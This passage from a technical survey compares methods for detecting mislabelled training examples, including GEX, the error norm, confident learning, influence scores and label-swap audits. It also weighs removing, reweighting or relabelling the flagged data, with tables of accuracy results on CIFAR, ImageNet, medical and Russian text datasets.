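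Only GEX did better than the error norm, and it needed more computation. The error norm took five runs of 20 epochs, or 100 epochs in all. The 32 copies for GEX took 800 steps each, or about 520 epochs in all. On MNIST, both methods had an AUC of 99.99%. On ImageNet, the extra computation was worthwhile, since GEX had an average precision of 95% and the error norm had 38%.

Part of the error norm's advantage comes from using earlier epochs than the compressed version of TracIn did. When all the scores come from the same late checkpoint, as in the previous section, simple scores and self-influence do about equally well.

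Simple scores can also work on a finished network. One compares an image's final features with the average features of each class, without using gradients. Its mean AUC across Li and colleagues' 22 settings was 0.888, compared with 0.838 for the loss and 0.733 for the vote of ten neighbours. With pair noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.956, higher than TracIn and confident learning but lower than the label-swap audit.

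A test with a few planted errors can quickly reveal that a detector's ranking is backwards, as it was for one simple score in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The F-score (unrelated to F1) counts how often a network predicts an image's given label and later stops predicting it. The idea is that the network repeatedly forgets mislabelled images. On ImageNet the score's AUC was only 1.6%, because the network had never predicted many of the wrong labels and so could not forget them. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 98.4%.

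### Conflicting results for confident learning

Confident learning was one of the weakest methods in Kim and colleagues' 2023 comparison, with an AUC of 57.6% on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors. But in November 2026, Li and colleagues reported that confident learning had a mean AUC of 96.9% over 11 sets of noisy labels, slightly higher than their own method.

The difference remains on the two sets of human labels that both groups used, so the noise does not explain it. Random errors at a rate of 10% should also be easy to find, and the AUC in Kim and colleagues' tests rose to 82.3% at a rate of 30%.

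Kim and colleagues used two folds and a ResNet-18, so each network learned from half the images. Li and colleagues used four folds and a pretrained ViT-S, which they trained for only 10 epochs per fold. Better features, more training data and less time to memorise errors gave Li and colleagues' later test an advantage.

The way of scoring may matter as much. Li and colleagues ranked examples by self-confidence, while Kim and colleagues do not state what they ranked by. If they used confident learning's yes/no flags, all the flagged examples would be tied, and so would all the others. The AUC is then

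$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - f)$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ the share of right labels flagged. Applying this to the flags that Li and colleagues report gives the middle column:

| Labels | 2026, self-confidence | 2026, flags only (calculated) | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 0.967 | 0.88 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 0.998 (20% wrong) | 0.98 (20% wrong) | 0.576 (10% wrong) |

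On the human labels, using flags instead of a ranking would account for about half the gap, and the weaker networks could plausibly explain the rest.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the AUC of 57.6% on CIFAR-10. Suppose a detector flagged every image whose predicted class differed from its label. With random label errors, its AUC would be that low only if the networks classified about 24% of the images correctly. Kim and colleagues' network reached a test accuracy of 91% when trained on all the noisy data, and training on half of it should not reduce that to 24%.

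A mistake in the experiment or the tables is more likely. The paper's figures for confident learning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are identical to its figures for the F-score on CIFAR-100, including the margins of error. The 57.6% is therefore poor evidence against confident learning.

The result of 0.969 doesn't guarantee a high AUC in other tests either. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.691 on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the labels in every class were changed to a similar class.

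Natural errors in scanned documents were harder still to detect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a human review of all 40,000 test pages in a collection of document images. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages, but confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Ranking the pages and inspecting as many from the top as there were errors gave a precision of 34.5% to 40%, about three times that of picking pages at random. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also reports that confident learning gains precision but loses much of its recall.

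Confident learning also relies on the held-out images resembling the training images. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of the held-out CIFAR-10 images, confident learning's estimate of the share of wrong labels rose by up to 10 points, although no label had changed.

### Wrong, ambiguous and rare images

A network's prediction can differ from an image's label because the label is wrong, because the image fits two classes, or because the network was trained on few images of that kind. All the scores in this section measure some form of this mismatch, so any of the three causes can make an image look mislabelled.

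*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* counts an ambiguous image's label as wrong if its true probability is below a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, an image belongs to one class with a probability of 99% and to another with 1%, and whether the second label is wrong depends on the purpose. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and when there are only a few similar images with two different labels, we cannot tell from the data whether one label is wrong or both are reasonable.

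Wrong labels are also concentrated on ambiguous images. Li and colleagues gave each image in the CIFAR-10 test set the label chosen by one random annotator, which made about 5% of the labels wrong. Images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class accounted for 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. Flagging all of these ambiguous images would therefore find most of the errors, but about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

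Mistaking an image for an error does the most harm when the image is rare. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measure memorisation by how much training on an example raises the probability that the network predicts its label. Suppose a data set has one hairless cat, which the network labels correctly 95% of the time if trained on it and 15% of the time otherwise, giving a memorisation score of 0.80. For an ordinary cat mislabelled "dog", the probabilities of predicting "dog" might be 95% and 2%, giving a score of 0.93. The two scores are close, but only memorising the hairless cat is useful, because it helps the network recognise other hairless cats.

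Kim and colleagues removed the 25,000 lowest-scoring images, half the training set, from CIFAR-10 with its original labels. When they scored the images with GEX, the error norm or the F-score, test accuracy fell by no more than about 0.5 points. In a data set with few errors, the top of a detector's list therefore contains many of the images that contribute most to the network's accuracy.

An unusual image does not always score high, however. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four influence scores, all computed with TracIn on the last layer of the network. Self-influence was the best at finding uniform noise and worked well when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. The other three measured an example's influence on a clean validation set:

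- the plain sum, in which positive and negative values can cancel
- the average size, ignoring signs
- the lowest influence on any one class

None of the four reliably found anomalies, such as pictures of clothing added to CIFAR-10 or images with altered brightness. The clothing was probably hard to find because the pictures resembled each other and shared a label, so removing any one of them changes little. Someone who wants to find anomalies as well as wrong labels needs a separate method for the anomalies.

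Combining several scores may help to separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. Fang and colleagues combine neighbour disagreement, the error norm and an image's distance from the nearest cluster centre, then automatically divide the examples into two groups. They report a recall of at least 98% on 100 ImageNet classes with 40% uniform noise, but a method can easily reach high recall by flagging many correct labels. Their method also treats a long distance as a sign of a wrong label, which is questionable because the distance does not depend on the label. A typical cat labelled "dog" is close to the centre of the cat cluster, while a hairless cat may be far from every centre. An image whose neighbours disagree with its label is therefore more likely to be mislabelled if it is close to a centre, and more likely to be rare if it is far from every centre.

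A detector can also learn to tell wrong labels from correct ones by training on planted errors. Jia and colleagues changed labels in CIFAR-100 and recorded the probability that a classifier assigned to each image's given label after every epoch. They then trained a small recurrent network to recognise the curves of the mislabelled images. The detector also worked on other image sets without retraining, and they report that it beat AUM. However, it needs a record of every epoch, and a rare image that the classifier learns late may produce much the same curve as a mislabelled one.

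## Reviewing, relabelling or removing the flagged examples

A detector produces a ranked list, but someone still has to decide where to cut off the list and what to do with the images above that point. A bad choice can lower accuracy even when the ranking is nearly perfect.

### Where to cut the list

If people will check the flagged images, the cut-off depends on how much time they have. At ten seconds an image, one reviewer can check 2,880 images in an eight-hour day. The reviewer can stop sooner if the last few hundred images contained hardly more errors than a random sample would.

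Automatic cleaning needs a cut-off that comes from the scores. Otsu's method tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0\, w_1\, (m_1 - m_0)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of examples below and above the cut-off, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their mean scores. This works well when the wrong labels form a separate peak, but the method returns a cut-off whether or not there is one. If the scores form a single bell curve, it cuts at the mean and flags half the data set. If they fall off exponentially, it flags the top 20%, whatever the true noise rate.

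*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) fits three bell curves to its scores instead of looking for one cut-off. It treats the three groups as wrong, ambiguous and correct labels, and changes only the labels in the wrong group. In preliminary tests with two groups, the method changed many correct labels of borderline images. The three-group fit has a similar weakness to Otsu's method, because it returns three groups even when every label in the data set is correct.

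The label-swap audit needs no cut-off. Li and colleagues tested it on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, using networks that had fitted the label errors, and found a precision of 94–98% and a recall of 31–72%.

### A worked case

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, and a detector has a precision of 94% and a recall of 60%. It finds 3,000 of the errors and flags 3,000/0.94 ≈ 3,191 images, so about 191 of the flagged images have correct labels. The other 2,000 errors stay in the data whatever happens to the flagged images.

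| Action | Images | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10.0% |
| remove 3,191 at random | 46,809 | 42,128 | 4,681 | 10.0% |
| remove the flagged images | 46,809 | 44,809 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| give flagged images a weight of 0.1 | 47,128 | 44,828 | 2,300 | 4.9% |
| relabel automatically, 73% of errors fixed | 50,000 | 46,999 | 3,001 | 6.0% |
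| human review without mistakes | 50,000 | 48,000 | 2,000 | 4.0% |

(The row for lower weights counts each flagged image as a tenth of an image.)

Automatic relabelling leaves a larger share of wrong labels than removal does, because it turns the 191 correct labels into wrong ones and picks the wrong replacement for 810 of the errors. But it also leaves about 2,200 more correct labels, so it is more attractive when data are scarce and the proposed labels are good. The 73% is the median for the label-swap audit's proposals over 19 sets of noisy labels. The figure was 77–93% on CIFAR-10N but only 39–65% on CIFAR-100N.

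Human review gives the best result here, but reviewers make mistakes. If they mislabelled 5% of the flagged images, 4.3% of all labels would still be wrong, the same as after removal. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes perfect relabelling in its comparison and warns that real relabelling can miss errors or add new ones. It argues that such mistakes would affect all detectors equally, which seems doubtful because reviewers have a harder job when a detector flags mostly ambiguous images.

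Users who do not trust the flags enough to delete examples can lower the examples' weights instead. LiNC learns such a weight for each example during training. Its target is $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha y$, a mixture of the network's prediction $p$ and the given label $y$, where $\alpha$ is the trust in the label. The gradient at the logits is the prediction minus the target, or $\alpha(p - y)$, so $\alpha$ acts exactly like a weight on the example. Trust falls when the loss on the given label exceeds the entropy of the prediction. For the cat image in the first section, the entropy is 0.83 nats. The loss is 0.41 with the label "cat", so trust rises, and 1.41 with the label "dog", so trust falls.

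### Accuracy after removal

Removing data changes accuracy even if the choice of examples is useless, so a fair test also removes the same number of examples at random. Li and colleagues did this in November 2026. They audited each finished network on its whole training set, removed the flagged images and trained again with the same settings. These are some of their results for ViT-S, in per cent:

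| Training labels | Share removed | Wrong among removed | Accuracy before | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 5.2 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 29.8 | 97.5 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 56.4 | 99.5 | 48.1 | 94.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 20.6 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| Food-101N | 14.2 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 |
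| CIFAR-100, clean | 1.2 | – | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.9 |

Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47. Random removal changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. The gain on CIFAR-100N is modest because the audit missed about half the errors, which left roughly 26% of the remaining labels wrong.

Most users can expect smaller gains than the largest ones, because the original networks had trained far past their peak in test accuracy. Early stopping alone would probably have recovered part of the difference. On ten sets of medical images with 10–50% uniform noise, LiNC raised accuracy at the end of training by 12.1 points on average, but raised the best accuracy reached at any epoch by only 1.3 points.

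More elaborate flagging methods also don't always work better. Across the 11 noisy ViT-S settings, accuracy averaged 77.3% before cleaning, 90.2% after removing the images flagged by label swap, 90.3% after removing those flagged by confident learning, and 85.8% after removing as many images by loss alone. Confident learning needed four extra training runs and removed up to 2.8 times as many images as the audit.

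In September 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested removal with influence on a trusted set, using CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise. The changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Share removed | Random | TracIn, trusted loss | TracIn, target logit | LiSSA, hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.58 | −1.97 | −1.57 | −1.46 |
| 5% | −0.83 | +1.30 | +1.45 | +1.21 |
| 10% | −1.67 | +1.06 | +3.20 | +2.21 |

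The target logit gave a better ranking than the trusted loss, and a larger gain. After the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest were removed, 13% of the remaining labels were wrong with the target logit and 16% with the trusted loss.

In the first row, removing 1% of the images lowered accuracy with every method. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the instability of such a small selection. But removing 450 random images should not lower accuracy more than removing 4,500, so the retrained networks may have had some other disadvantage against the original ones. Comparing each method with random removal of the same number of images avoids this problem, and TracIn with the target logit was then ahead by 1.0, 2.3 and 4.9 points.

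### Accuracy after relabelling

In 2023, Kim and colleagues combined several scores with Otsu's method and relabelled every flagged image. Their rule sets the given class $m$ to zero and gives each other class $k$ the value

$$\tilde y_k = \frac{\log(1 - p_m)}{(K-1)\log p_k}$$

where $p$ are the network's predicted probabilities. The results, in per cent, were mixed:

| Score | CIFAR-10, 10% random errors | CIFAR-100, 10% random errors | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
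|---|---|---|---|---|
| no relabelling | 90.94 | 72.35 | 68.63 | 55.50 |
| GEX | 93.54 | 75.04 | 73.94 | 57.13 |
| error norm | 89.40 | 61.72 | 72.01 | 47.58 |
| TracIn | 91.24 | 72.07 | 68.36 | 54.87 |
| nearest neighbours | 91.58 | 66.12 | 69.12 | 50.03 |
| F-score | 78.94 | 58.67 | 53.50 | 44.34 |
| all labels correct | 95.75 | 79.08 | 95.75 | 79.08 |

Only GEX helped on all four data sets. The error norm lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 10 points, although it had ranked wrong labels above correct ones there with an AUC of 96%. The cut-off therefore probably caused the drop, and Kim and colleagues also attribute the failures to Otsu's thresholding method. GEX has an advantage with this method because its scores for wrong labels form a separate peak.

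Even with GEX, accuracy with the "Worst" labels stayed far below the 95.75% reached with correct labels. The relabelling rule may partly explain this. For the mislabelled cat in the section on fitted labels, the rule gives cat 0.38 and ship 0.15 before the network fits the label "dog", and 0.48 and 0.41 afterwards. The new label then rules out "dog" but hardly favours "cat" over "ship".

Newer methods correct labels gradually. CANOLA, the 2026 framework from Nguyen and colleagues, first estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class. It then trains a network whose predictions have to explain the noisy labels after passing through these error rates. Once the loss has settled, it blends the prediction into the label:

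$$\text{new label} = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\,\text{old label}$$

The whole procedure repeats about ten times. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the network gives an image labelled "dog" a 0.9 probability of being a cat. The image's value for cat rises to 0.45, which is too low to change the label. If the next network also gives cat 0.9, the value rises to 0.675 and the label changes. If the next network gives cat only 0.3, the value falls to 0.375 and the label stays "dog".

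A vision-language model labelled a set of satellite and aerial photographs and got 35.9% of the labels wrong. Replacing labels outright in each round reduced that share to 28.7%, while blending, the more cautious method, reduced it to 21.2%. On Clothing1M, CANOLA cut the share of wrong labels from 38.3% to 28.5% and raised the F1 score of a classifier trained on the labels from 61.0 to 65.7.

Other correctors sometimes made the labels worse. On news articles labelled by a language model, SiDyP raised the share of wrong labels from 19.0% to 29.9%. On a question-and-answer dataset, the neighbour-based method Docta raised it from 40.0% to 48.4%. Such failures are partly due to the type of noise. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that competing methods left 23–28% of labels wrong under asymmetric and instance-dependent noise, while its own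 method, Relabeler, left about 8.5%.

A classifier can get worse even when relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels. On a set of abdominal scans, CANOLA reduced the label error rate from 27.6% to 21.5%, yet the classifier's F1 score fell from 80.4 to 75.1. With another version of the labels, CANOLA and Docta both reached a label error rate of 14.8%, but the F1 score was 82.7 with CANOLA and 87.1 with Docta. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it matters which labels a method corrects. One possible explanation is that a network's corrections leave consistent errors, which do more damage than scattered ones. Anyone who relabels automatically should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on verified examples rather than rely on a count of corrected labels.

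### Text data

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, studied self-influence as a way to clean data for translation, question answering and detecting toxic comments. They argue against removing a fixed percentage of examples. More than 90% of their web-crawled translation data was noise, so even if they removed a perfectly chosen 10%, almost 90% of the remaining data would be noise. In other data, many high-scoring examples are still useful, and some naturally occurring errors have low scores.

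Their alternative divides the ranking into buckets, and an algorithm chooses which bucket to train on at each step. It favours the buckets that have recently improved the model most, for instance by lowering the loss. The mixture can change during training, and nobody has to set a cut-off in advance. The models in this work are now outdated, but its objection to fixed percentages still holds.

A recent test on Russian text shows why both the untouched data and random removal are needed for comparison. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, removed all the examples flagged by confident learning from three data sets. The F1 scores were:

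| Task | Training examples | Removed | Before | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotion | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| acceptable grammar and meaning | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| whether one sentence implies another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

On the second task, confident learning beat random removal but did worse than no cleaning. Beating random removal shows only that the flagged examples were less useful than average, not that the model is better off without them.

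Results improved only on the smallest data set. The researchers take the high share of flagged examples there as a sign of very noisy labels, but a weak model would also disagree with a third of the labels. The test set has only about 290 examples, so the gain of 0.013 could be due to chance. A second detector, which removes examples that remain hard for the model during training, did not improve results on any of the three data sets.

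### How cleaning does harm

Detectors tend to flag unusual images, so the 191 correct labels in the worked case are not a random sample. Removing flagged images can delete the only picture of a hairless cat in a data set along with the mislabelled images. Bejan and colleagues make the same point about under-represented text.

False alarms can also concentrate in a few classes. In a data set with 100 classes of 500 images, removing 191 correctly labelled images hardly matters if they are spread evenly, but if they all come from two similar classes, those classes lose about a fifth of their images. In the Russian grammar task, 1,289 of the 1,567 removed sentences belonged to the "unacceptable" class, which was already the smaller one. Random removal does not reproduce this imbalance, so a better control removes as many random examples from each class as the method did. A user can also limit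 the damage by capping the share removed from each class and sending the remaining flagged examples to a reviewer.

Relabelling can copy a network's own mistakes into the data. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sweaters are wrongly labelled "knitwear". Because the error is consistent, a detector flags the 400 correct labels, and automatic relabelling changes those to "knitwear" too. The share of wrong labels rises from 60% to 100%, and running the detector again would find nothing because the labels now all agree. Moturu and colleagues warn that repeated errors of this kind may be a particular risk for rare classes and under-represented groups of patients. Cleaning can also reduce accuracy when few labels are wrong. On one of their data sets with 10% noise, LiNC lowered the final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%.

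One way to check flagged labels in a two-class dataset is to train a model on the flagged examples alone, as in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026). If the model's AUC on the test set is below 0.5, the flagged labels tend to be the reverse of the test labels. This supports flipping them, but it can't confirm that any particular label is wrong. In its flipping experiments, the study changes only the labels that all its detectors flag.

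Most of these studies clean only the training set, so errors in the test labels can hide an improvement or make it look like a loss. If 500 of 10,000 test images are sweaters labelled "knitwear", a network that has learned to recognise sweaters scores up to 5 percentage points lower than one that has learned the mistake. Bejan and colleagues found that filtering by self-influence helped more on test data from a different source than on test data from the same source. They suspect that errors shared by the training data and the same-source test data had inflated the scores of the unfiltered models.

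Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of 3.4% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, and correcting them changed the ranking of some models. People should correct test labels by hand, without seeing the predictions of the models being compared. Deleting the test images that a detector flags would also remove many hard images that are correctly labelled, which would make every model look more accurate than it is.
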